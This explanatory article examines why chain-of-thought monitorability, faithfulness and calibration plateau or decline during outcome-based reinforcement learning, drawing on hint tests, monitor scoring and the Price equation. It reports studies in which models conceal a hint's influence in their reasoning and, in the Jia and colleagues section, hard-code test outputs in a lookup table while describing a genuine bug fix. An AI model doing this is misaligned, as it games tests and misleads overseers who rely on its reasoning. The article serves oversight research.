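# Why do side benefits of outcome-based reinforcement learning saturate early?

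## What outcome-based training rewards, and how its side effects are measured

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding it only for its final result, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Developers apply it to models that have already learned to predict text, mainly to make them better at mathematics, science and programming. The model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering, but the reward does not depend on what the reasoning contains. Some desirable properties improve during training anyway. The best documented is how well the written reasoning shows what influenced the answer, which matters because many researchers hope to supervise AI systems by reading that reasoning. The improvement often comes early and then stops well short of the best possible score, and there is no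 settled explanation for this.

### How the training works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, when a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name. It kept the objective of earlier training on human preferences but replaced the learned model of those preferences with a checking function.

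*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training cycle. The model makes several complete attempts at a prompt, and a checker scores each one, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

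DeepSeek's model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is a fairly pure example of outcome-based training. For mathematics, the checker compared the final answer with the known solution; for code, it ran a set of test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to attempts that put their reasoning between prescribed tags, regardless of what the reasoning said. Over 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, though DeepSeek had not rewarded any of these changes.

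The algorithm behind this run was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt. How far an attempt's reward lies above or below the group's average is its advantage. Write R for the attempt's reward, μ for the group's mean reward and σ for the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. GRPO then computes

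advantage = (R − μ) / σ

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division:

advantage = R − μ

In a group of eight attempts with three correct, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Without dividing by the standard deviation, σ, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the formula for right-or-wrong rewards as σ = √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of attempts and k is the number correct. Here σ is √15/8, about 0.484, so the advantages after division are about 1.29 and −0.77. The division matters most for lopsided groups. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and about 2.65 with it.

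If all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets all eight attempts right about two times in three, so a fixed set of problems provides less training signal as the model masters them.

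GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, including the reasoning. It therefore reinforces a lucky guess at the end of a muddled argument as strongly as a clean derivation. A sentence in which the model admits to following a hint becomes more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong, and the checker cannot distinguish a candid sentence from a misleading one.

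### Why anyone would expect a side benefit

Outcome-based training can therefore change properties that the reward does not explicitly target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call these properties hitchhiker traits in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Training amplifies or suppresses them by moving probability towards some answers and away from others. A side benefit is an improvement in a desirable trait that the reward does not measure. Hitchhiker traits can also be harmful, and nothing in the algorithm favours desirable traits over harmful ones.

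Outcome-based training may still encourage models to be open about what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suggest that models often reason poorly about a factor unless they write it down. If so, a model that mentions the relevant factors will be right more often, and rewarding correct answers will reinforce the habit of mentioning them. They contrast this with older training, in which a reward model trained to imitate human judgements grades the whole response. Such a grader may give a lower score to an answer that admits to deferring to somebody's opinion. When they used GPT-4o as the grader, it preferred responses without the admission. They treat this as indirect evidence because they had no access to the reward models that companies used.

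*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, similarly argues that if developers put no direct pressure on the style or content of the reasoning, a model gains nothing by hiding information in it and may gain by including it. The study also raises the concern that limiting the length of the reasoning rewards compression, and ordinary prose is not the most compact way to think.

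A more formal version of the hope exists for a neighbouring property, the correctness of the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assume that correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, that faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and that groups are large. Let p be the share of attempts whose reasoning is correct. The expected advantage, before the division by σ, is then

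(1 − p)(α − β) for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β) for faulty reasoning.

Suppose correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α = 0.9, faulty reasoning does so with probability β = 0.3, and a fraction p = 0.4 of samples reason correctly. Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of 0.36 and faulty reasoning gets −0.24, even though the checker scores only the final answer. On these assumptions, p should keep rising towards 1.

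Correct reasoning can still hide what decided the answer. A model that has spotted a leaked solution can write a flawless proof without mentioning the leak. The argument extends to openness only if attempts with open reasoning earn the reward more often than attempts without it, which presumably varies a lot between tasks. Where this condition holds, it is even more puzzling that openness stops rising halfway.

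### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought can show what drove the answer in two senses, faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how closely the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can identify a given property of the model's behaviour from its output. It therefore depends partly on the monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is entirely faithful but in French, so a monitor that can't read French couldn't use it.

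*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a case for each direction of the gap. In one, a model analysed code for security flaws. Suppressing a direction in its internal activations that tracked whether the reasoning identified a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence of a link between the stated reasoning and the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, graded the analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, below the 0.53 that always choosing the most common grade would have scored.

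In the other case, a monitor could distinguish answers that a hint had changed from answers it had not. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. A rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful.

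Faithfulness and monitorability can also change separately under the same training. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer correctly with shorter reasoning. They could not observe the models' computation, so they measured faithfulness by how much reading a model's reasoning on one question helps someone predict its answer to a similar question. If prediction accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, the gain is 15 of the 40 percentage points available, a score of 0.375. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models' answers became less consistent. Monitorability largely held up, except when the reasoning was very heavily compressed.

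*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) defines monitorability partly in terms of faithfulness but scores it mainly by what a monitor can detect, so its curves are evidence about monitorability in that narrower sense.

### The hint test and its score

Most of the evidence comes from hint tests, such as one by Chua and Evans. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a cue added, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept only the questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged that the cue had made the difference; repeating the cue's words was not enough. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence of the professor cue in 59% of cases, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without the emphasis on reasoning.

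The size of that gap depends on the cue. R1's rate was 25% when the cue was a black square beside the suggested option, and no model's rate was much above zero when the user objected and asked "Are you sure?" R1's training was also not purely outcome-based. Unlike R1-Zero, it went through later stages with rewards for human preferences, including a safety reward based on the reasoning as well as the answer.

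An acknowledgement rate by itself leaves out false alarms. A monitor that flags every answer would catch all the influenced ones and be useless. Guan and colleagues therefore score monitorability with g-mean², which multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it lets pass. A monitor that flags 60% of influenced answers and passes 95% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, one that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect monitor scores 1. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because it depends on how often the model follows hints, which may well change during training.

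Hint tests need one adjustment because a model sometimes picks the hinted answer without any help from the hint. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. Guan and colleagues give the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that share, and proportionally less if it flags fewer. They combine results from prompts with and without the hint to calculate the true negative rate. Some of the score's weaknesses could themselves flatten a curve.

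### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives only ten answers, all with 90% confidence, and six are right, its ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Lower ECE is better, so the curve falls as calibration improves.

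ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If ten more answers have 50% confidence and seven are right, their gap is 0.20 in the other direction, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.25. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) also report a version that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, which gives 0.15 in this example. They do so because a rise in accuracy alone can lower ECE during reinforcement learning.

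### What it means to saturate

"Saturate" can mean that a curve has stopped rising or that a score has reached its maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It uses "saturation" only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum score, and "stagnation" when they are merely indistinguishable.

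Side benefits plateau, meaning that they stop improving for a stretch of training although they are still below their maximum. The highest average g-mean² that Xiong and colleagues recorded was about 0.64 for one starting model and 0.57 for the other, on a scale that runs to 1. The plateau needs explaining because these scores still had room to rise, whereas scores of 0.98 would have left little to explain.

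A plateau is only one of three shapes in the published curves. In the two large OpenAI runs that Guan and colleagues followed, monitorability rose at the start and then, on average, stayed roughly steady. In some of the runs by Xiong and colleagues, it rose and then fell after the first 300 steps. Other properties decline from the start. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness often declined during training in models that handle both images and text. Calibration also tends to decline. In a GRPO run by Ma and colleagues, average confidence climbed steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the overconfidence measure worsened from 0.312 to 0.362.

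These shapes call for different explanations. A plateau suggests that whatever pushed the property up has run out, or that something now balances it. A rise followed by a fall requires an opposing force that later becomes stronger, and a decline from the start gives no sign of a benefit. Telling the shapes apart takes measurements at several points in training, because a comparison of the first and last models can't distinguish a property that goes from 0.30 to 0.50 and stays there from one that climbs to 0.65 and drops back to 0.50. Chua and Evans compared finished models, so their 59% and 7% figures don't show which path R1 took.

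## Faithfulness and monitorability over the course of training

The plateau was first reported in a 2025 study by Anthropic. According to Xiong and colleagues, the study found that monitorability often improved early in outcome-based training, then levelled off or fell. Several groups have since tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training) to see how the openness of the model's reasoning changed. Some found the same early rise, while others found no change or a decline.

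### Two frontier runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes the study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports the results closest to commercial practice. In the two large runs it covers, monitorability rose at first and then held roughly steady. OpenAI concluded that training at its current scale does not materially degrade monitorability, but stressed that these were only two data points and that a much larger run might still cause a decline.

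The 13 evaluations, spread over 24 environments, cover much more than hint tests. Some add something to the prompt, as a hint test does, and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. This breadth makes it less likely that the plateau is specific to one kind of hint. However, an average over so many tests can stay level while some scores rise and others fall. Scores do differ between tests, and OpenAI's models did very badly on one that checks whether the reasoning reveals a wish to agree with the user.

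OpenAI had reasons to expect monitorability to fall besides the pressure that length limits put on the reasoning. A model may find high-reward answers more easily if it avoids lines of thought that sometimes end in low-reward ones. Training updates are also noisy, so the style of the reasoning could drift. If any of these effects were present in the two runs, they were too weak to lower the overall score. This is mildly good news for supervising models by reading their reasoning, since monitorability did not fall overall despite a great deal of optimisation for something else. But it doesn't explain why the same training raised monitorability at first and then stopped doing so.

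### Two small models on different training data

Xiong and colleagues could vary the training data, which makes their experiment more informative about causes. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from examples to write long chains of thought. Each main run was 800 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at every prompt. The reward was for correctness, plus a bonus weighted at 0.1 for putting the reasoning in the prescribed format.

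The training data consisted of 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 programming problems, 3,600 science problems and 5,000 instruction-following prompts. An instruction-following prompt sets constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Four of the runs each used one kind of data, one used all four kinds, and one used all except instruction following.

For most of the tests, the researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice version, the hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, a snippet of code that appeared to leak the grading function, or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, served as the monitor, and the score was g-mean². The researchers left out any test set on which the hints changed the model's behaviour by less than 5%, because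 there was too little influence to detect.

They then divided training at step 300. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score. The late gain is any further improvement on that early best. The figures below are averages over both models on tests of science, programming and general knowledge. The averages exclude mathematics tests, so the mathematics row shows how training on mathematics affected monitorability in the other subjects.

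| Training data | Early gain in g-mean² (steps 0–300) | Late gain in g-mean² (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early gain is larger in every row, even though the late phase is 200 steps longer. With instruction-following data, the score rose by about 0.057 per 100 steps in the early phase and 0.006 in the late one, roughly a ninefold slowdown. With all four kinds of data, the rate fell from 0.05 to about 0.018. That run did not really plateau, since more than a third of its total gain came after step 300. The score fell only in the mathematics row.

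Xiong and colleagues suggest that exposure to several subjects becomes more valuable as the early gains run out. The amount of data may matter too. If each step used 128 prompts, as is usual for batch sizes like theirs, the mathematics run had gone through its 5,000 problems nearly eight times by step 300 and about twenty times by step 800. The run on all four kinds of problem had 18,600 problems and went through them fewer than six times, so even by its end it had repeated them less than the mathematics run had by step 300. Heavy repetition could use up the training signal as the model masters the problems. It can't be the whole explanation, because the programming run also went through 5,000 problems about twenty times and still gained 0.04 late on.

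The early gains may also be overstated, because each one is the best of several measurements. If a model's true score never changed and each measurement were typically off by 0.04, the best of six checkpoints would still look about 0.05 better than the start, on average. The science gain of 0.06 is not much bigger than that, although averaging over two models and several tests should have removed some of the noise. Gains of 0.11 and more are harder to explain as noise. The late gain is measured from the same peak, which noise may have inflated, so the slowdown can look sharper than it was.

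The averages also hide some declines. After training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on the science tests and much less monitorable on programming and on a test of sandbagging. In the sandbagging test, the prompt gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, and the monitor looks for that reason in the model's reasoning. The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. In a separate experiment, after 400 steps of training on mathematics, the smaller model's average g-mean² was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with a medium set and 0.21 with hard ones, which the model had solved in at most half of its 16 attempts.

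Across checkpoints, scores on science, programming and general knowledge tended to rise and fall together. This suggests a common cause, and the main candidate Xiong and colleagues consider is falling entropy, meaning that the models' outputs became less varied. Mathematics scores followed the others less closely, perhaps because some of the mathematics tests required free-form answers and used different hints.

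### Whether the gains come from greater capability

In most of the runs by Xiong and colleagues, average performance on their capability benchmarks kept improving throughout training, including while monitorability levelled off. The exception was training only on instruction following, which made the smaller model highly monitorable while its benchmark performance dropped substantially. These results don't fit well with the idea that monitorability is not a separate side benefit and improves simply because more capable models explain themselves better. If that were the case, monitorability should stall when capability does.

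The researchers also correlated monitorability with capability across checkpoints and found that the sign of the correlation was inconsistent. For the smaller model, monitorability on mathematics rose with capability, but in other subjects the correlation was often negative. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative on mathematics and more strongly positive on programming. Among models that had not trained on instruction-following data, skill at following instructions had a weak or even negative correlation with monitorability.

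Xiong and colleagues conclude that monitorability can be independent of capability. This seems right for training as a whole, but a correlation over a whole run is a poor test of what happened at the start. Suppose a model's accuracy at five checkpoints is 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, and its monitorability is 0.30, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40. Monitorability rises with accuracy at first, yet the correlation over all five checkpoints is only about 0.35. Without the first checkpoint, it is −0.77. A plateau or a late decline will weaken the correlation even if one process drove both improvements early on. The weak correlation does rule out the simplest explanation, that every gain in capability brings a gain in monitorability.

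### Curves that stayed flat

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) found that capability rose substantially but faithfulness did not rise with it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 15,000 questions that require facts from several supplied documents. Some questions could not be answered from the documents, and the correct response to those was "I don't know". At every training step, they calculated what share of the model's reasoning steps were supported by the evidence needed for the answer.

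The share was 51.4% at the start, and neither ordinary GRPO nor TruthRL, another outcome-based method that penalises invented answers, improved it meaningfully. A method that also checked the individual steps raised it to 82.5%, so it had room to rise. During the same GRPO training, the share of correct responses on this benchmark rose from 59.2% to 79.4%.

Gui and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean something closer to good use of evidence. A model can cite the right document and still take its answer from memory, so their flat line is not directly comparable to OpenAI's. It is still some evidence against the argument by Wen, Liu and colleagues that rewarding correct answers should make correct reasoning more common. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that irrelevant steps don't always lead to wrong answers. If a model reaches the right answer after two supported steps and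 two irrelevant ones, an outcome reward reinforces all four, and the share of supported steps stays at 50%.

Arav Dhoot found another flat result by comparing public checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo-3 first learned to predict text, then trained on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation), and finally with RLVR. Dhoot chose 100 multiple-choice questions that the initial model could usually answer and planted a wrong answer as a hint in a block of metadata in the prompt. Each checkpoint attempted each question 20 times. When an attempt followed the hint, a judge model checked whether the reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

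Concealment was lowest after supervised fine-tuning, at 43% of the attempts that followed the hint. It rose back above 50% after preference optimisation, and RLVR did not meaningfully change it. The initial model had the highest concealment rate, but largely because most of those attempts repeated the question at great length. RLVR did reduce how often the model followed the hint, to the lowest rate of any stage. When the final model did follow it, the reasoning usually cited another part of the metadata, such as a listed success rate, and did not mention the planted answer.

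Dhoot's comparison could easily have missed a modest change. The initial model followed the hint in about one attempt in ten, and the final model did so less often, so no more than about 200 attempts out of 2,000 could show concealment. With so few attempts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points, and more after accounting for repeated attempts at the same question. A smaller repeat on another benchmark showed a similar pattern, with more noise. The comparison also has no checkpoints from within the RLVR stage, so it would have missed a rise in openness that later reversed. Still, it suggests that earlier stages of training can affect openness more than RLVR does.

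### Curves that declined

Apple researchers observed the decline in image-and-text models. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 32,000 questions on spatial relations, 15,000 counting questions and, in some runs, about 2,100 geometry problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone.

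The researchers use "faithfulness" to mean only that the final answer agrees with the reasoning before it. For example, a response fails if the reasoning concludes that a car faces left but the answer is "right". A judge model made the comparison. When the researchers tested three different judges on existing models, all three agreed on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. This is a much weaker requirement than revealing the influence of a hint, because a model can hide a hint completely and still give the answer that its reasoning supports. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because an answer that contradicts the written reasoning is very unlikely to have come from it.

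Accuracy generally rose during training, while the share of responses whose reasoning was both correct and consistent with the answer generally fell, even on ordinary questions with no misleading text. In a hypothetical case where accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and the share with such reasoning falls from 65% to 60%, the proportion of correct answers without it grows from about 7% to 25%. Adding geometry problems, in which a correct answer often depends on explicit reasoning, did not stop the decline. Training on examples with misleading captions did not stop it either, although it made the models harder to mislead.

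*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea of an early rise. The paper tracks ordinary GRPO step by step in three settings, mainly as a baseline for its own methods. In one, the small model Gemma 3 1B learned arithmetic from prompts that included a guess by a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy without doing any arithmetic. The model learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong, and its reasoning mentioned the guess at a low and unstable rate throughout training.

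A missing mention might just be an omission, so Jia and colleagues also tested what controlled the answer. They changed the professor's number either in the prompt or where it appeared in the reasoning, and measured how far each change moved the model's probabilities for the answer. Write C for the shift after changing the reasoning and P for the shift after changing the prompt. Their score is

(C − P) / (C + P)

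A score of 1 means that only the reasoning affects the answer, and −1 means that only the prompt does. If C is 0.2 and P is 0.6, the score is −0.5. Under ordinary GRPO, the score became more negative during training, as the model relied increasingly on a direct route from the hint to the answer that the written reasoning did not show. The score is better evidence about faithfulness than a count of how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

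In another setting, larger Gemma models repaired faulty programs and earned their reward by passing tests that were visible in the prompt. They often cheated with a lookup table of the expected outputs for those tests. The pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests. The reasoning under ordinary GRPO almost never mentioned the lookup table and typically described a genuine attempt to find the bug.

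In both of these settings, training rewarded a shortcut whether or not the model admitted to using it, so it is perhaps unsurprising that openness did not improve. The remaining setting offered no such shortcut during training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems and added wrong hints only when testing it on 1,000 further problems. Among the responses that followed a hint, explicit acknowledgements and looser mentions both became rarer as training progressed. When the researchers changed how the updates worked but kept the same reward, the looser mentions settled at around 90%. Rewarding only the final answer therefore does not necessarily make a model less open.

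### Where the curves agree and conflict

None of these outcome-based runs produced a sustained rise towards full openness. Xiong and colleagues' run on all four kinds of data came closest, as it slowed down but kept improving. The hint test itself allows high rates of acknowledgement. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model, acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, compared with 54.3% for a distilled DeepSeek model.

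The findings conflict most sharply on mathematics. Xiong and colleagues trained models on math problems without hints and found an early gain of 0.11, whereas Jia and colleagues trained in much the same way and found a decline.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the scores measure different things. Jia and colleagues counted how often the model acknowledged in its reasoning a hint it had followed, whereas g-mean² also rises when the monitor raises fewer false alarms. If a monitor flags 60% of influenced answers and passes 60% of the others, it scores 0.36. If it later flags 50% and passes 90%, its score rises to 0.45 even though it catches fewer influenced answers. The same run could therefore appear to improve on one measure and decline on the other. This difference can't explain the whole disagreement, because the direct test of what controlled the answer in the arithmetic setting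 also showed a decline.

The starting models also differed, which seems the more promising explanation. Xiong and colleagues began with models that already wrote long chains of thought. The mathematics run by Jia and colleagues, the flat runs by Gui and colleagues and the image-and-text runs at Apple all began with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 family. A model that already writes long chains of thought may tend to discuss features of the prompt, and outcome-based training can strengthen an existing tendency. An ordinary chat model may have much less of that tendency to strengthen, as DeepSeek-V3's low rate in the hint test by Chua and Evans suggests. The OLMo-3 comparison fits this explanation less well, because supervised fine-tuning had made that model relatively open and RLVR still brought no visible gain, although preference optimisation had undone some of the openness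 before RLVR began.

Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. The Apple researchers found that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes diverged more than runs on different data. In a related experiment on model size, OpenAI trained each model only once and warned that this might explain one outlier. Late gains of 0.03 with one kind of data and 0.05 with another are therefore weak evidence that the data caused the difference. The contrast between an early rise and a steady decline is much larger. Testing the explanation for it would require training both kinds of starting model on the same problems, using several seeds and measuring them with the same score.

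## How a trait that is not rewarded rises with one that is

Rewarding correct answers can also make open reasoning more common, if it appears more often in a model's correct answers than in its wrong ones. Similarly, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, the foxes also developed floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats within a few generations. Soubki and colleagues show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe this kind of indirect selection, also describes how unrewarded traits change during training. The equation suggests why a side benefit might rise early and then stop, though real training differs from this simple account in several ways.

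### The Price equation

To apply the equation, give every pair of a prompt and an answer a trait score, s. For openness, s could be 1 if the reasoning admits to following a hint and 0 if it does not. The trait level, T, is the average score, with each pair weighted by its probability. A training update multiplies the probability of each pair by some factor ω, which is above 1 for answers that became more likely. The trait level then changes by

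ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here E is an average under the model before the update, and Δs is the change in a given answer's score. The covariance Cov(ω, s) is positive when the update tends to make high-scoring answers more likely. Biologists call the covariance term "selection" and the other term "transmission".

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are open, and an update multiplies the probability of each open answer by 1.2. The share rises to 48%, and the covariance is 0.08. Transmission is zero in this example because whether a text is open doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. Transmission matters for traits that researchers measure inside the model, because an update can change how strongly the same text activates an internal feature. The feature's average activation can then shift even if the model's answers stay the same.

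The proof is short and assumes only that an update can't give probability to an answer that had none before. The equation therefore holds for practically any update. It does not include reward, and adding reward requires a further assumption about how training changes probabilities. If each update multiplies an answer's probability by 1 + η × advantage, where η is a small step size, then the average level of a trait in the output changes by η times the trait's covariance with the advantage. The trait rises if it is more common in answers that score above average, and falls if it is less common.

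Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined how likely an answer was to earn the reward, and they varied the correlation between that quality and a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. A trait that none of the possible answers had could not change.

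*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewarding correct answers made Qwen2.5-7B write code less often when answering logic puzzles. Random rewards and rewards for format alone had no significant effect, which suggests that the decline came from the link between code and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. Llama models almost never wrote code before or after training.

Soubki and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. At the start, five were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong answers, and five had almost no relation to correctness. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which kept transmission at zero. Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally rose and those associated with wrong answers generally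 fell. The covariance formula closely matched separate measurements of these changes, with a correlation of 0.98.

The features stopped changing after about three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. It was about 16% in the first three training batches and 63% in the last three. This plateau in the features resembles the one in monitorability, on a much smaller scale. Because transmission was zero, the plateau means the covariance between these features and the changes in probability fell to about zero within a few updates.

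One plausible reason is that the earliest gains came from learning to stop after solving the problem. A base model that has just seen four worked examples may solve the problem and then invent another, and the checker read the last answer in the output. Learning to stop would raise accuracy quickly and remove whatever features went with the extra text. Later gains in arithmetic might then be mostly unrelated to those features. The researchers did not test this.

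### A toy case with a ceiling

Selection can produce a plateau even in a very simple case, which I use here only as an illustration. Suppose a model is trained on one prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, and each answer's probability grows in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. Let p be the model's accuracy, f1 the trait's frequency among correct answers, and f0 its frequency among wrong ones.

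The average reward is p, so correct answers grow at the rate 1 − p and wrong answers shrink at the rate p. Accuracy then rises at the rate p(1 − p). All correct answers grow by the same factor, so the mix of correct answers stays the same and f1 does not change. By the same reasoning, f0 does not change either. The trait level is

T = p × f1 + (1 − p) × f0 = f0 + p(f1 − f0)

and it changes at the rate

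p(1 − p)(f1 − f0)

which is exactly the covariance between the trait and the reward.

Suppose 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones are open. As accuracy rises from 30% to 90%, the share of all answers that are open rises from 16% to 28%. That share cannot exceed 30%, the rate among correct answers before training, because training makes correct answers more common without making them more open.

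The table shows this example at equal time intervals. The last column gives the chance that a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones.

| Time (arbitrary units) | Accuracy | Trait level | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.160 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.208 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.252 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.279 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.292 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.297 | 12% |
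| 6 | 0.99 | 0.299 | 5% |

About two-thirds of the possible gain comes in the first two intervals, and the curve then flattens far below 1, which roughly matches the early saturation in question. On this account, the height of the plateau depends on the starting model, and a developer could estimate it before training by sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and measuring how common the trait is among them. If the trait is less common among correct answers, f1 − f0 is negative and the trait declines from the start. Expressions of doubt are a likely example, which matters for calibration.

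The toy case can't reproduce early saturation because its trait level is a linear function of accuracy, so the trait can stall only when accuracy does. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability often levelled off while capability was still improving, and the GSM8K features behaved similarly.

Adding a second kind of problem fixes this. Suppose half the problems are easy to learn, with f1 = 0.5 and f0 = 0.1, and the other half are harder, with the trait at 0.2 among both right and wrong answers. Accuracy starts at 0.3 on both halves. When the model's accuracy on the easy half rises to 0.9, overall accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the trait level rises from 0.21 to 0.33. When accuracy on the harder half then rises to 0.9, overall accuracy also reaches 0.9, but the trait level stays at 0.33. For this to explain the real plateaus, openness would have to help most on the problems that models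 learn first, which is possible but so far only a guess.

### How the training signal runs out

Real training also slows down because it learns from small groups of answers. As Bay and Yearick set out, a group of G answers at accuracy p is unanimous, and so teaches GRPO nothing, with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

A group of eight samples has about a 99% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers when accuracy is 0.5, 34% when it is 0.95 and 8% when it is 0.99. Groups of 64 would raise the 8% to about 47%, but they take eight times as many samples.

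The signal can also be missing at the start. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that only 0.08% of a small model's responses to GSM8K problems were correct when the prompt contained no examples. At that rate, more than 99% of groups of eight responses would contain only wrong answers. With three worked examples, 18.3% of responses were correct and 80% of groups contained both right and wrong answers. Training on a hard problem therefore can't increase a side benefit until the model sometimes solves it.

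*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a real GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, 53.6% of groups were unanimous early in training, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. Mixed groups thus became about 18% less common. In Xiong and colleagues' run on instruction-following data, the rise in monitorability slowed about ninefold. The two runs used different data, but a loss of signal like the one on MATH looks much too small to explain such a slowdown.

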